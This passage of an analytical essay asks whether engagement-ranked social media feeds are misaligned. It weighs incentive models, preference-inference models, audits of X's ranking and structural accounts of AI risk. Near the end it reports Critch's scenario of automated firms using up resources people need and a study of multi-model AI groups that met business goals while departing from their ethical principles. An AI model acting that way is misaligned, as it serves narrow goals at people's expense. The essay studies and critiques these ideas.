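The benefit is the same in every row. As with other habits, the user of a more addictive service needs more of it to get the same satisfaction. The user would choose the first row, but a company that earns money by the hour would choose the last. It wouldn't go any higher, because the user would then do better not to join. In this example, a monopolist that charged a flat fee would have no reason to make the service addictive. It could charge up to 0.48 for the version in the first row. At that price, the user would be no better off than in the last row but wouldn't waste 2.4 hours of every day.

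In the model, people know how addictive a service is before they join, and they can protect themselves only by staying away. Someone who can use the service in moderation would do better than the table shows. The company holds back only to avoid putting people off, so people who don't see the habit coming would do worse.

### Does weak competition make it worse?

Cooper and Arnao, of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, argued in the online publication ProMarket in 2025 that platforms would have to design their feeds around what users want if users had plenty of good alternatives. People join a social network because other people are on it, so they may stay even if they would prefer the design of a smaller rival. A big network also has more data with which to target advertisements and choose engaging posts. Because its users are unlikely to leave, it can concentrate on what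 advertisers want.

TikTok is an awkward case for this argument. It took on the established companies and won a huge audience, and YouTube and Instagram responded by copying its feed of short videos from strangers. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok also sells advertising and maximises engagement, so its arrival produced better ways of holding attention and little else. But if that is right, more competition won't help users much as long as every competitor makes money the same way.

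A US court has since rejected the idea that Meta faces little competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 the court ruled that Meta has no monopoly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) explains. Some of the best evidence came from outages. When Facebook and Instagram went offline in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of other apps, and when TikTok went offline for half a day in January 2025, Facebook and Instagram picked up the largest shares of its users' time. The ruling may not be final, since MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case.

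If the court is right, the argument about incentives can no longer rely on a monopoly, but it may still hold. Ichihashi and Kim find that competition can make platforms either more or less addictive. A user with several platforms to choose from can more easily refuse a bad one, which encourages all of them to improve. But each platform can also gain by taking users' time from the others, and this matters most when users have little time to spare.

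Suppose the user in the table has only an hour and a half a day. A single platform with no addictive features would get all of that time and gain nothing by adding them. Two such platforms would get 45 minutes each. If one raised its addictiveness to 0.5, the user would still join both but would spend an hour on it and half an hour on its rival. The rival has the same incentive, and with these numbers both settle at about 0.33. The user's net gain is then 0.39, compared with 0.48 from the single platform.

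Nobody knows how well the model fits real platforms, but it describes what happened after TikTok arrived better than the idea that more competition gives users better feeds. The first premise requires only that a company earns money from attention, whether it is a monopolist or one of several rivals.

### Users and bystanders

Critics of engagement ranking often conflate two complaints. One is that the feed serves its users badly, which is a principal-agent problem. The other is that it harms people who don't use it, or who suffer from its effects on others, which is an externality.

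Cooper and Arnao worry mainly about users. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest is trying to eat less. Myers reports a similar mistake at X, where the Stanford researchers found that the algorithm treats outrage as interest. Bullock and Korinek worry mainly about the public. Korinek and Balwit use "externality" for harm to both groups, since they count consumers who fall for a manipulative system among its victims.

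The difference matters because a company could solve one problem and leave the other. Suppose a feed showed people only what they were still glad to have seen a week later. Some of them would be glad to have seen their political opponents humiliated, and public life may be worse for it. A feed that keeps people up too late watching cookery videos wastes their time but does little to anyone else. Giving users more control or better alternatives would help with the cookery videos, but dealing with the humiliating posts would take something that makes the company account for harm to other people, such as a tax or a regulation.

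For the fourth premise, users and bystanders both count as people other than the company. But harming users may eventually cost the company money, because dissatisfied users can leave and take their advertising revenue with them. Cooper and Arnao think engagement ranking already keeps some people off social media altogether. Bystanders have no such revenue to withdraw, so the claim that the ranker served its operator is stronger when they are the victims.

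### The defence that people want these feeds

Some defenders of the companies accept that the rankers worked as intended and deny that anything went wrong. *In Defense of Algorithms*, published in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, says it is "no secret" that technology companies design their products to keep people coming back, and points out that television networks and amusement parks do too. On this view, sorting for engagement means sorting for what moves people, and what the algorithm shows them reflects their own passions.

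The magazine's evidence suggests that users' choices matter more than critics assume. A 2015 study in *Science* of 10.1 million American Facebook users found that people's choices did more than the ranking to limit how much news they saw from the other political side. A 2022 study of 1,181 people on YouTube found that most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial or gender resentments. They typically subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended such videos to non-subscribers. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips suggest that journalists and academics like to blame the algorithm because doing so implies an easy solution, in which Google accepts lower profits and journalists and academics regain their old influence.

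The court in the Meta case also found that Meta showed more videos from strangers, and fewer posts from friends, because users preferred the videos. The judge found it "impossible to believe" that consumers would want the Facebook and Instagram of ten years earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout With FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals*. The FTC cited surveys in which users were unhappy with the apps, but the court decided that these mostly reflected the tone of news coverage.

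Economists disagree about whether advertising is bad for users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,810 Facebook users installed a browser extension that hid 82% of the advertisements for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on the site. Most people evidently don't mind the advertisements much, but they are very sensitive to prices. In simulations based on these results, users were better off with advertising than with a subscription. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, reach the opposite conclusion with a theoretical model in which some users believe advertisements too readily. Those users buy too much, and their extra demand raises prices for everyone else.

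The Facebook experiment is good evidence that people would rather see advertisements than pay, but it doesn't show what they think of the posts between the advertisements. The simulations hold the quality of the posts constant, and the main complaint about advertising is that it gives the company a reason to choose worse posts.

The defence from demand has a similar gap, because it assumes people want what they click on. That leaves Cooper and Arnao's objection unanswered, since their guest did eat the potato chips. The court's findings are better evidence because they compare whole apps over time. But Instagram could be better than it used to be and still worse than it would be if Meta earned nothing from the extra hours people spend on it.

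As a reply to the numbered argument, the defence accepts the first three premises and disputes the harm in the fourth. If it is right, the feeds have neither kind of alignment problem. Showing that users get what they want would not establish this, because a product can please its buyers and still harm other people, so Reason also argues that feeds are not to blame for polarisation. It cites research showing that polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before Facebook existed and has increased most among the groups least likely to use social media. This is strong evidence that feeds are not the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. A small effect on a whole country's politics could still be a large harm that no platform has to bear.

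## The view that engagement misled the operators too

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a company that cared only about its users might not build a good feed, so incentives may not be the whole problem. The company in the paper's model has no advertisers to please, but it still goes wrong because it infers what people want from what they do.

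Economists call this inference revealed preference. It assumes that someone who chooses one thing over another likes it better, and it fails when people do things they would rather not do. This paper also uses Cooper and Arnao's party host with the potato chips, as a kind person who has misunderstood the guest. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. A platform is more likely than a host to make this mistake. Posts don't come with nutrition labels, and the platform has so many to choose from that it is like a host who can engineer each chip to make people eat more.

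On this view, the companies wanted satisfied users and took engagement as a sign of satisfaction. If so, the rankers failed their operators as well as their users, which Korinek and Balwit would call a failure of direct alignment.

### A user in two minds

The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and sees items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how much time it will lose to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants.

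Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A visit starts with items that the user wants. After each one there is a chance of 1 − q that they have had enough, so this stage lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. The user then wants to leave but can't until an item fails to hook them. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. Adding these up gives an average of p/(1 − p) extra items, each of which costs the user W and brings nothing. Engagement (T, the expected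 number of items) and the user's welfare (S) are therefore:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The platform observes T but not S.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. The user wants two items on average and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

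| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Extra items | Engagement (T) | Welfare (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A company that looked only at the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Engagement peaks at p = 0.8, where the four extra items cancel out everything the user gained from the two they wanted.

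The same thing happens with other numbers. As long as the user keeps coming, a higher p means a longer visit, so engagement peaks at the last point before the user gives up, where S is zero. Ichihashi and Kim's monopolist, which earned money by the hour, pushed its users just as far knowingly and for profit, whereas this company thinks it is helping.

### When engagement is a good guide

Longer visits can also mean happier users. If the platform had instead found posts that kept the reflective side interested for longer, raising q from 0.5 to 0.75 with p at zero, the average visit would have grown from two items to four and welfare from 4 to 8. In the third row of the table, visits also last four items, but welfare is only 2. The company can't tell these cases apart from visit length alone.

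Real content often mixes the two, since a moreish post may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + p, so each item is worth more as moreishness rises. Welfare now rises at first and peaks at p ≈ 0.29, while engagement keeps rising until p ≈ 0.85, where welfare is again zero. A company that checked its metric against users' satisfaction early on would have seen both rise, and might have stopped checking.

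Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without impulsive behaviour, for example when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered them a single short video. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best the company can do.

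The paper suggests several ways for a company to find out which situation it is in:

- Survey users after their visits. If p is greater than q, satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer.
- Ask people how much time they want to spend, and compare the answer with how much they do spend. In the model, the difference is the number of extra items.
- Count visitors as well as the length of visits.
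- Suggest a break. Someone who is still interested will carry on, but someone who is merely hooked may leave.

Counting visitors works because people differ in what else they could be doing. In the example, a second user with a W of 2 would stop visiting once p passed 0.5. If the platform raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, the average visit among people who still come grows from 3 items to 3.5, but the total falls from 6 items to 3.5.

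All of these checks are feasible, and many platforms already run surveys. The company in the model sees only the length of visits, so it knows less than any real company. Kleinberg and colleagues assume good intentions to isolate the effect of the mistake, and they acknowledge that profit may be a large part of the real problem. Their result shows that a well-meaning company could have built a harmful feed, but it isn't evidence that the real companies meant well.

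### How much value an engagement target can lose

Engagement can mislead a company even when users have no inner conflict about what they want. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), users always choose what is best for them, but engagement records only whether they chose something, not how much they valued it.

In their model, the platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of users and have negative value for the rest, and the platform doesn't know in advance which users like them. If 1% of users love niche items, for example, each one is worth 99 on average to them and −1 to everyone else, while a popular item is worth 1.

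When the fraction is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing everyone two popular items forever, so it never discovers which users would have loved something else. Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts by showing one popular and one niche item, then switches to popular items for users who don't seem to want the niche ones. The table shows how the two policies differ. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives to each screen relative to the one before it, so a platform with a factor of 0 counts only the current screen.

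| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss is so small because the experiment is short. On a mixed screen, a typical user picks something about 76% of the time, compared with 84% on a screen with two popular items. But when niche fans are very rare, the formulas imply that a typical user sees only 1.1 mixed screens on average before the platform stops showing them niche items. A niche fan benefits for as long as they use the platform.

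Nearly all of that benefit goes to the few niche fans, and everyone else loses slightly despite the 53% average gain. The size of the gain also depends on the assumption that the rarer the fans are, the more each of them benefits. Besbes and colleagues got similar results in simulations where the platform didn't know how users' tastes were distributed, as long as few people liked niche items. Nobody has measured how much value a real feed loses this way.

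Suppose a company faced the trade-off in the third row, knew the figures and refused. It would be passing up a feed 50% more valuable to keep about one choice in 800. Advertising revenue could hardly explain that unless the company cared almost nothing about its users. Incentives are a better explanation when helping users is expensive.

A company that didn't know the figures would refuse simply because its A/B test showed a fall in engagement. It would see no gain, because it doesn't measure value. A short test would also exaggerate the loss, since it would consist largely of the experimental screens. So a company that leaves this value unrecovered may be mistaken or indifferent, and whether it ever tried to find out matters. It had some reason to try, even commercially, as Besbes and colleagues cite research linking more varied recommendations to better long-term retention.

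### What users of X said they wanted

Researchers outside the company have tested whether engagement misrepresents what people want on X. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023, when the site was still called Twitter. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

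Users rated tweets in Twitter's ranked feed only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, and those in the ranked feed were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The extra time was therefore a poor guide to whether people wanted the posts, especially the political ones.

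The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms for user retention and people return to things that make them feel good. Participants felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This was the only one of their five main predictions that the results didn't support. If researchers who study these systems could overestimate how well a platform's tests protect its users, the people running the tests could too.

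Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer were hostile towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So a company that knew exactly what its users wanted could still leave much of the harm to bystanders in place. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and when they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

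The Stanford-led study that Myers described, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked users about their values instead of about individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users, chosen to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party, completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model identified which values each post expressed. The researchers then checked which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to put in the For You feed.

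Rank correlations run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. People's values had a rank correlation of 0.302 with the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.150 with what the algorithm amplified. The correlation with amplification was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a second study, it was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

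Replies may explain this. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies had a slightly negative correlation with their values. X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, according to documentation from 2023. Someone who argues with a post they hate may therefore be shown more like it and reply to those as well.

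Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test. Their evidence on individual behaviour consists of 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of reactions were replies, which would be about 65. Twitter's original weights compensated for the rarity of some reactions, so the high weight on replies doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted arguments.

Neither audit shows what the operator wanted. A company would have produced this feed whether it mistook replies for interest or knew better and wanted the replies anyway. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the Stanford-led study, told Myers that platforms "misinterpret" angry engagement as a desire for more of the same. That may be true, but the researchers studied the feed, not the company's beliefs. Milli and colleagues published their results in March 2025, so from then on, anyone at X who still believed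 that engagement showed what people wanted had public evidence to the contrary.

### Can anyone measure alignment with users?

A more basic objection is that "aligned with users" may not mean anything definite. Vendrov and Nixon asked in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) why recommenders weren't aligned already, given how many people would benefit. They thought the research was too difficult and risky for any one company to pay for, especially if its rivals could use the results. In the comments, an engineer who had worked on Netflix's recommender replied that they didn't know what the question meant. The engineer said the system was already aligned in the basic sense that people obviously preferred its recommendations to random ones. Without a way to measure better alignment, the engineer couldn't tell whether they were making progress.

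The engineer also doubted that asking people would help. Only a small fraction of Netflix users rate what they watch, and most ignore the controls for customising their recommendations. People may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix gave them the documentaries and they cancelled, the engineer asked, would that mean they had never really wanted Netflix? Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so the engineer thought it should be aligned with its users as long as they spend their money on what they want.

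One commenter proposed that a recommender should at least leave people better off than they would be without it, which is a harder test than beating random recommendations. The commenter had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, and so wasn't sure it passed. Another suggested tracking behaviour, such as whether people search for something to watch or let autoplay continue, and checking this against surveys of whether the service improves their lives. A third proposed asking small groups of citizens to deliberate about what the system should aim for.

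Later experiments answered part of the objection. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they would ideally want, and found that people were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. But the ideal recommendations left people feeling that they had spent their time better, and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Netflix would presumably care about that last result, because it suggests that giving people the documentaries needn't make them cancel.

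*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) goes further and re-ranks people's Twitter feeds according to values they choose. Across 188 feeds, the new order had almost nothing in common with the engagement-based one. The average Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.06. This shows that a company could build a very different feed around stated values, though not necessarily a better one.

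Rohin Shah, commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's post, explained why such alternatives might work badly. A company could collect only a limited number of considered judgments, so a model trained on them might make bad mistakes about unfamiliar posts. The people who gave the judgments might not resemble other users, or they might reject everything frivolous when asked to reflect, which would make the feed so dull that nobody used it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a company that trusted only users' reflective side could underestimate how much that side enjoys some frivolous content, like a few potato chips.

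The engineer was right that no single scale exists. Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, while Epstein and colleagues found that the algorithm worked against its users' values. The studies took place at different times, but they also measured different things, and a feed could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Yet a company can discover that something is wrong without a complete scale. If people say they don't want the political posts its feed picked for them, the company has learned that its metric is unreliable for political posts, even if it can't say exactly how good the whole feed is.

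### After the mistake is known

Engagement ranking could plausibly have begun as an honest mistake, since engagement data were plentiful and the first improvements may well have made users happier. It is harder to believe that companies kept making the same mistake for years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* came out of a 2024 workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven major platforms. The participants saw "much unrealized potential" in signals such as survey answers, and thought using them could benefit both the companies and society. So by then, people inside the industry knew that engagement left out a lot.

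A company can know that its metric is flawed and still lack a replacement. The workshop participants also described serious technical barriers, including a lack of good data, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than ordinary behaviour does. According to Milli and colleagues, many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, but engagement still dominates. A well-meaning company might move this slowly because it doesn't yet trust the alternative.

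That excuse is weaker for angry replies on X. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, who responded publicly when the Stanford-led study came out in August 2026. Bier said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He wrote, "We were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more" of it. In July, X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and Bier said that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

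This is much better evidence about the operator than either audit, because it comes from someone who helped run the product. It shows that the company knew replies could be a bad sign. The remedy required only information about who was friends with whom, which X already had, so there was no need for surveys or a new theory of what people value. A lack of data therefore can't explain why the change came 16 months after Milli and colleagues' results appeared.

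Bier didn't say when the company learned the cause. If it found out in June and fixed the problem in July, it behaved as a well-meaning company should. If it had known for years, at some point it chose to leave the problem unfixed, though perhaps only because a small team had other priorities. The longer the company knew about a simple remedy, the less its original misunderstanding excuses it.

A company that wanted only engagement might have made the same change if it thought ragebait was driving people away. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which ranking hostile posts lower on Twitter didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts, so some improvements may reduce engagement very little. A company's choice is more informative when it knew its feed was serving people badly and fixing it would have reduced engagement. A company that valued engagement only as a sign that people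 were happy would have had no reason to protect engagement once it knew they weren't.

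## The view that company, market and algorithm fail together

Some researchers blame both the algorithm and the incentives behind it. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace what happens to a user's wish for meaningful connection with other people. The ranker measures it as engagement, the company as daily active users and the stock market as quarterly revenue. Each step loses more of what the user wanted, so the revenue figure that investors use to judge the company reflects very little of it.

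On this view, AI systems and the institutions around them have to be aligned at the same time. A ranker that could recognise real connection would still belong to a company that measures its success by daily users, and managers might well remove it if that number fell. A company that cared about connection would still have to answer to investors. Even if the investors cared about it too, someone would still have to build a ranker that could recognise it.

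### Three ways for a feed to be misaligned

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from the principal-agent problem and argues that misalignment arises along three axes:

- **Objectives:** how well the quantity a system maximises captures what the principal really wants.
- **Information:** how well people can observe, understand and check what the system does.
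- **Principals:** whose interests count when the people involved want different things.

Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others, although they interact. LaCroix's example is predictive policing. A police force wants less crime, but its software learns from arrest records, which mostly reflect where officers have been. The software sends more officers to the same places, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The residents most affected have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it.

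LaCroix doesn't apply the axes to a feed, but they fit one fairly well. X's weight on replies was a poor objective because it counted an angry reply as a sign of interest. Users couldn't see which posts the ranker had passed over, and the company's A/B tests couldn't detect harm that reached both test groups. X, its users, its advertisers and people who never open the app also want different things from the feed. In the summer of 2026 X improved the objective by favouring replies to friends, then improved the information available by publishing its weights. Neither change gave people outside the platform any say, nor did Milli and colleagues' experimental feed, which relied on what users said they wanted.

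The same feed can be aligned for one party and misaligned for another. LaCroix divides the parties into "shareholders", who build, deploy, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. This division suits feeds poorly because it makes both Meta and a user who can't stop scrolling shareholders, when the complaint is that Meta exploits the user. It is clearer to say each time which party the feed is aligned or misaligned for.

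LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem to be managed through institutions such as regulators, audits and public consultation. He also argues that for complex goals nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even in principle, because a reliable measure of the gap between a proxy and the true goal would provide a better proxy. This claim is too strong for feeds, since surveys have measured part of the gap and companies already use predicted survey answers to close some of it.

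A more serious limitation is that the axes don't show how much each one contributed. A company's ignorance of harm belongs on the information axis, and its indifference to harm belongs on the principals axis. LaCroix's account covers both, so it is a good checklist but doesn't help decide between them.

### When better predictions make things worse

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) offers a more specific mechanism, called functional misalignment. It is a mismatch between an algorithm's designed task of predicting observable behaviour and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. Lerman calls it "functional, not intended" because the system performs as designed.

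Quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A ranker that learns from observed behaviour therefore learns mostly about people's reflexes. What it shows them then affects what they do, and their behaviour becomes the next round of training data. Lerman argues that, across millions of users, this cycle amplifies outrage, envy and hostility between groups.

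The best evidence for the feedback part comes from MusicLab, an experiment without personalised ranking. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, and the site listed the songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the winners varied widely between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success. The site had no advertising and no sophisticated algorithm, so a feedback loop can evidently distort a ranking without either, though song charts are very different from political polarisation.

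Lerman argues that better prediction with a bad objective "may accelerate" the misalignment, though many people assume that a feed would serve its users better if it predicted their behaviour more accurately. In an invented example, a ranker chooses one of two posts, one worth 2 to the user and the other worth −1, by picking the one predicted to get more reactions. The worse post gets more reactions if the posts are about politics, and the better one does if they are about cookery, so more accurate prediction would harm the user only in the first case.

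| How often the prediction is right | Average value, politics | Average value, cookery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 100% | −1 | 2 |

Engagement rises down the table in both cases. In a feed with equal numbers of both kinds of choice, the average value would stay at 0.5 however accurate the predictions became. So the effect of accuracy depends on how often the more engaging post is the worse one. Milli and colleagues' results look like a mixture of the two columns, since Twitter's ranking did worse than chronological order on political tweets but slightly better overall. Lerman's warning is well founded for political posts but probably wrong for many others.

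The same reasoning weakens the case for two popular remedies. Collecting more data about clicks only improves the prediction of clicks. Transparency helps outsiders judge a feed, but knowing exactly how it exploits their reflexes doesn't rid users of them. Lerman would rather limit the feedback loop itself.

Lerman also attributes much of the rise in adolescent mental illness to this mechanism, while acknowledging that researchers still debate whether social media causes it. The mechanism explains how a feed could do such harm, but we need separate evidence to establish whether feeds have done it, and how much.

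### Obedient systems and unwanted results

In the "flash crash" of 2010, stock-trading algorithms belonging to many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell (2023) use it in *TASRA* as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. Russell's earlier book, *Human Compatible*, modelled humanity and its machines as if there were one of each. He and Critch now say this view "is not enough".

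Andrew Critch had developed the idea in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In his main story, companies automate their management to avoid falling behind their competitors. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Competition leads to the same outcome whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

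Ichihashi and Kim's model of two competing platforms resembles Critch's stories, though none of those is about feeds. Each platform's ranker does what its owner asks, but when the two platforms compete for an hour and a half of a user's day, their addictive features cut the user's net gain from about 0.76 to 0.39 without winning either platform any extra time. If only one platform dropped these features, it would lose about ten minutes a day to its rival.

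Someone who wants to change such an outcome should look at the whole market. tkgilbert, explaining Critch's concept in a comment, suggests examining monopolies, regulation and unions before the conduct of particular firms. Critch thinks both levels matter and compares them to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. He adds that it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Similarly, a company that would never limit addictive features alone might accept a limit that also applied to its rivals.

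But companies have some choice even under competition. One reviewer, who assigns Critch's post to everyone they mentor, objected that it assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when large ones can delay it for a long time. X had enough freedom to cut ragebait sharply with one change to its weights. A company with that much freedom is responsible for what it does, even if the market may explain why it was tempted.

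It is also doubtful that the machines in Critch's story are obedient. Shareholders need air and water like everyone else, so software that really served their interests wouldn't let a company use up either one. Feeds don't raise this problem, because a platform's shareholders can live comfortably with angrier politics. A ranker can therefore serve their interests and still contribute to a result that most people dislike.

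Some experimental evidence suggests that good behaviour by individual AI systems doesn't carry over to groups. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a study of AI models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Organisations of several such models achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but their solutions followed the principles less well. Großmann notes that nobody had shown the individual models to be perfectly aligned, so the groups may just have magnified existing faults.

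### Systems that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the whole of society. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't neglect people altogether while they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over the work, that need disappears and people's deliberate influence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. Society can drift away from what people want even if no AI system rebels and each one "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

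Kulveit and colleagues make only passing remarks about feeds, and their main argument doesn't depend on them. They say that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have made content increasingly addictive, and they count social media algorithms among the dangers that society has slowly learned to recognise. They also expect human artists to cater to AI audiences, much as creators now cater to recommenders.

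Feeds also lack the central element of the scenario Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which institutions no longer need people. A platform that sells advertising earns nothing without human attention. But it needs people as an audience, which gives it much more reason to keep them watching than to protect their wellbeing. An employer who wants productive workers, by contrast, has to care at least a little about their health and education. Feeds are therefore a mild example of that scenario, because people can still damage the business by leaving.

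### Are tobacco companies misaligned too?

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to markets and governments as well as software. By that definition a tobacco company is badly misaligned, and they would probably agree, since they cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture. But if the word also covers tobacco companies, calling a feed misaligned doesn't identify a problem specific to AI.

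Großmann sharpens this objection. Some people call a system misaligned when it departs from a specified target, such as its developer's intentions, and others when it causes harm. Anyone who infers from harm that a system missed its target turns misalignment into a "catch-all explanation" that no evidence could refute. Because nobody can observe intentions directly and people can reconstruct them afterwards, almost any bad result can be called unintended. Großmann prefers negligence law's approach, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. Even Edelman and colleagues, who want to align institutions as well as machines, worry that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance.

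The usual reply is that automation makes a bad institution more dangerous. Critch and Russell compare a future AI industry to the oil and tobacco industries, which were hard to regulate partly because the companies interfered with regulation. They argue that an AI industry could do the same, potentially much faster.

Speed can make a feed more harmful or easier to fix. A ranker can adapt to a new user within minutes, but X could also undo much of the damage from its reply weight within weeks, whereas cigarette makers could not reverse the damage to smokers' lungs that quickly. Scale barely distinguishes feeds from cigarettes, because tobacco companies reached most of the world without AI. Personalization is a stronger distinction, because tobacco companies couldn't make a different cigarette for each smoker.

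The reply is strongest on human cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials and soldiers can question or refuse orders, which keeps even bad governments somewhat tied to human values. Similarly, a newspaper publisher who wanted angrier front pages had to persuade editors with professional standards, some of whom would have argued or resigned. A ranker applies a new weight automatically. Engineers and managers can still object, but there are far fewer of them per reader, and none of them sees most of what the feed shows.

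The reply justifies worrying more about automated institutions than about ordinary ones, but not using a single word for every kind of failure. Asking "for whom?", as LaCroix does, removes most of the confusion. For example, a tobacco company is aligned with its owners and misaligned with smokers. That description is true and informative, though it has nothing to do with AI.

Critch and Russell classify harms by who was responsible and what those people expected. Some technologies have no single responsible creator, some turn out worse than their creators expected, and some do harm that their creators foresaw and allowed for the sake of profit or influence. They call the last kind "willful indifference", and their examples include mental illness and misinformation. A feed could move from the second kind to the third without any change to its code if its operator learned of the harm and decided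 to leave the feed alone.

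## What goals the companies set

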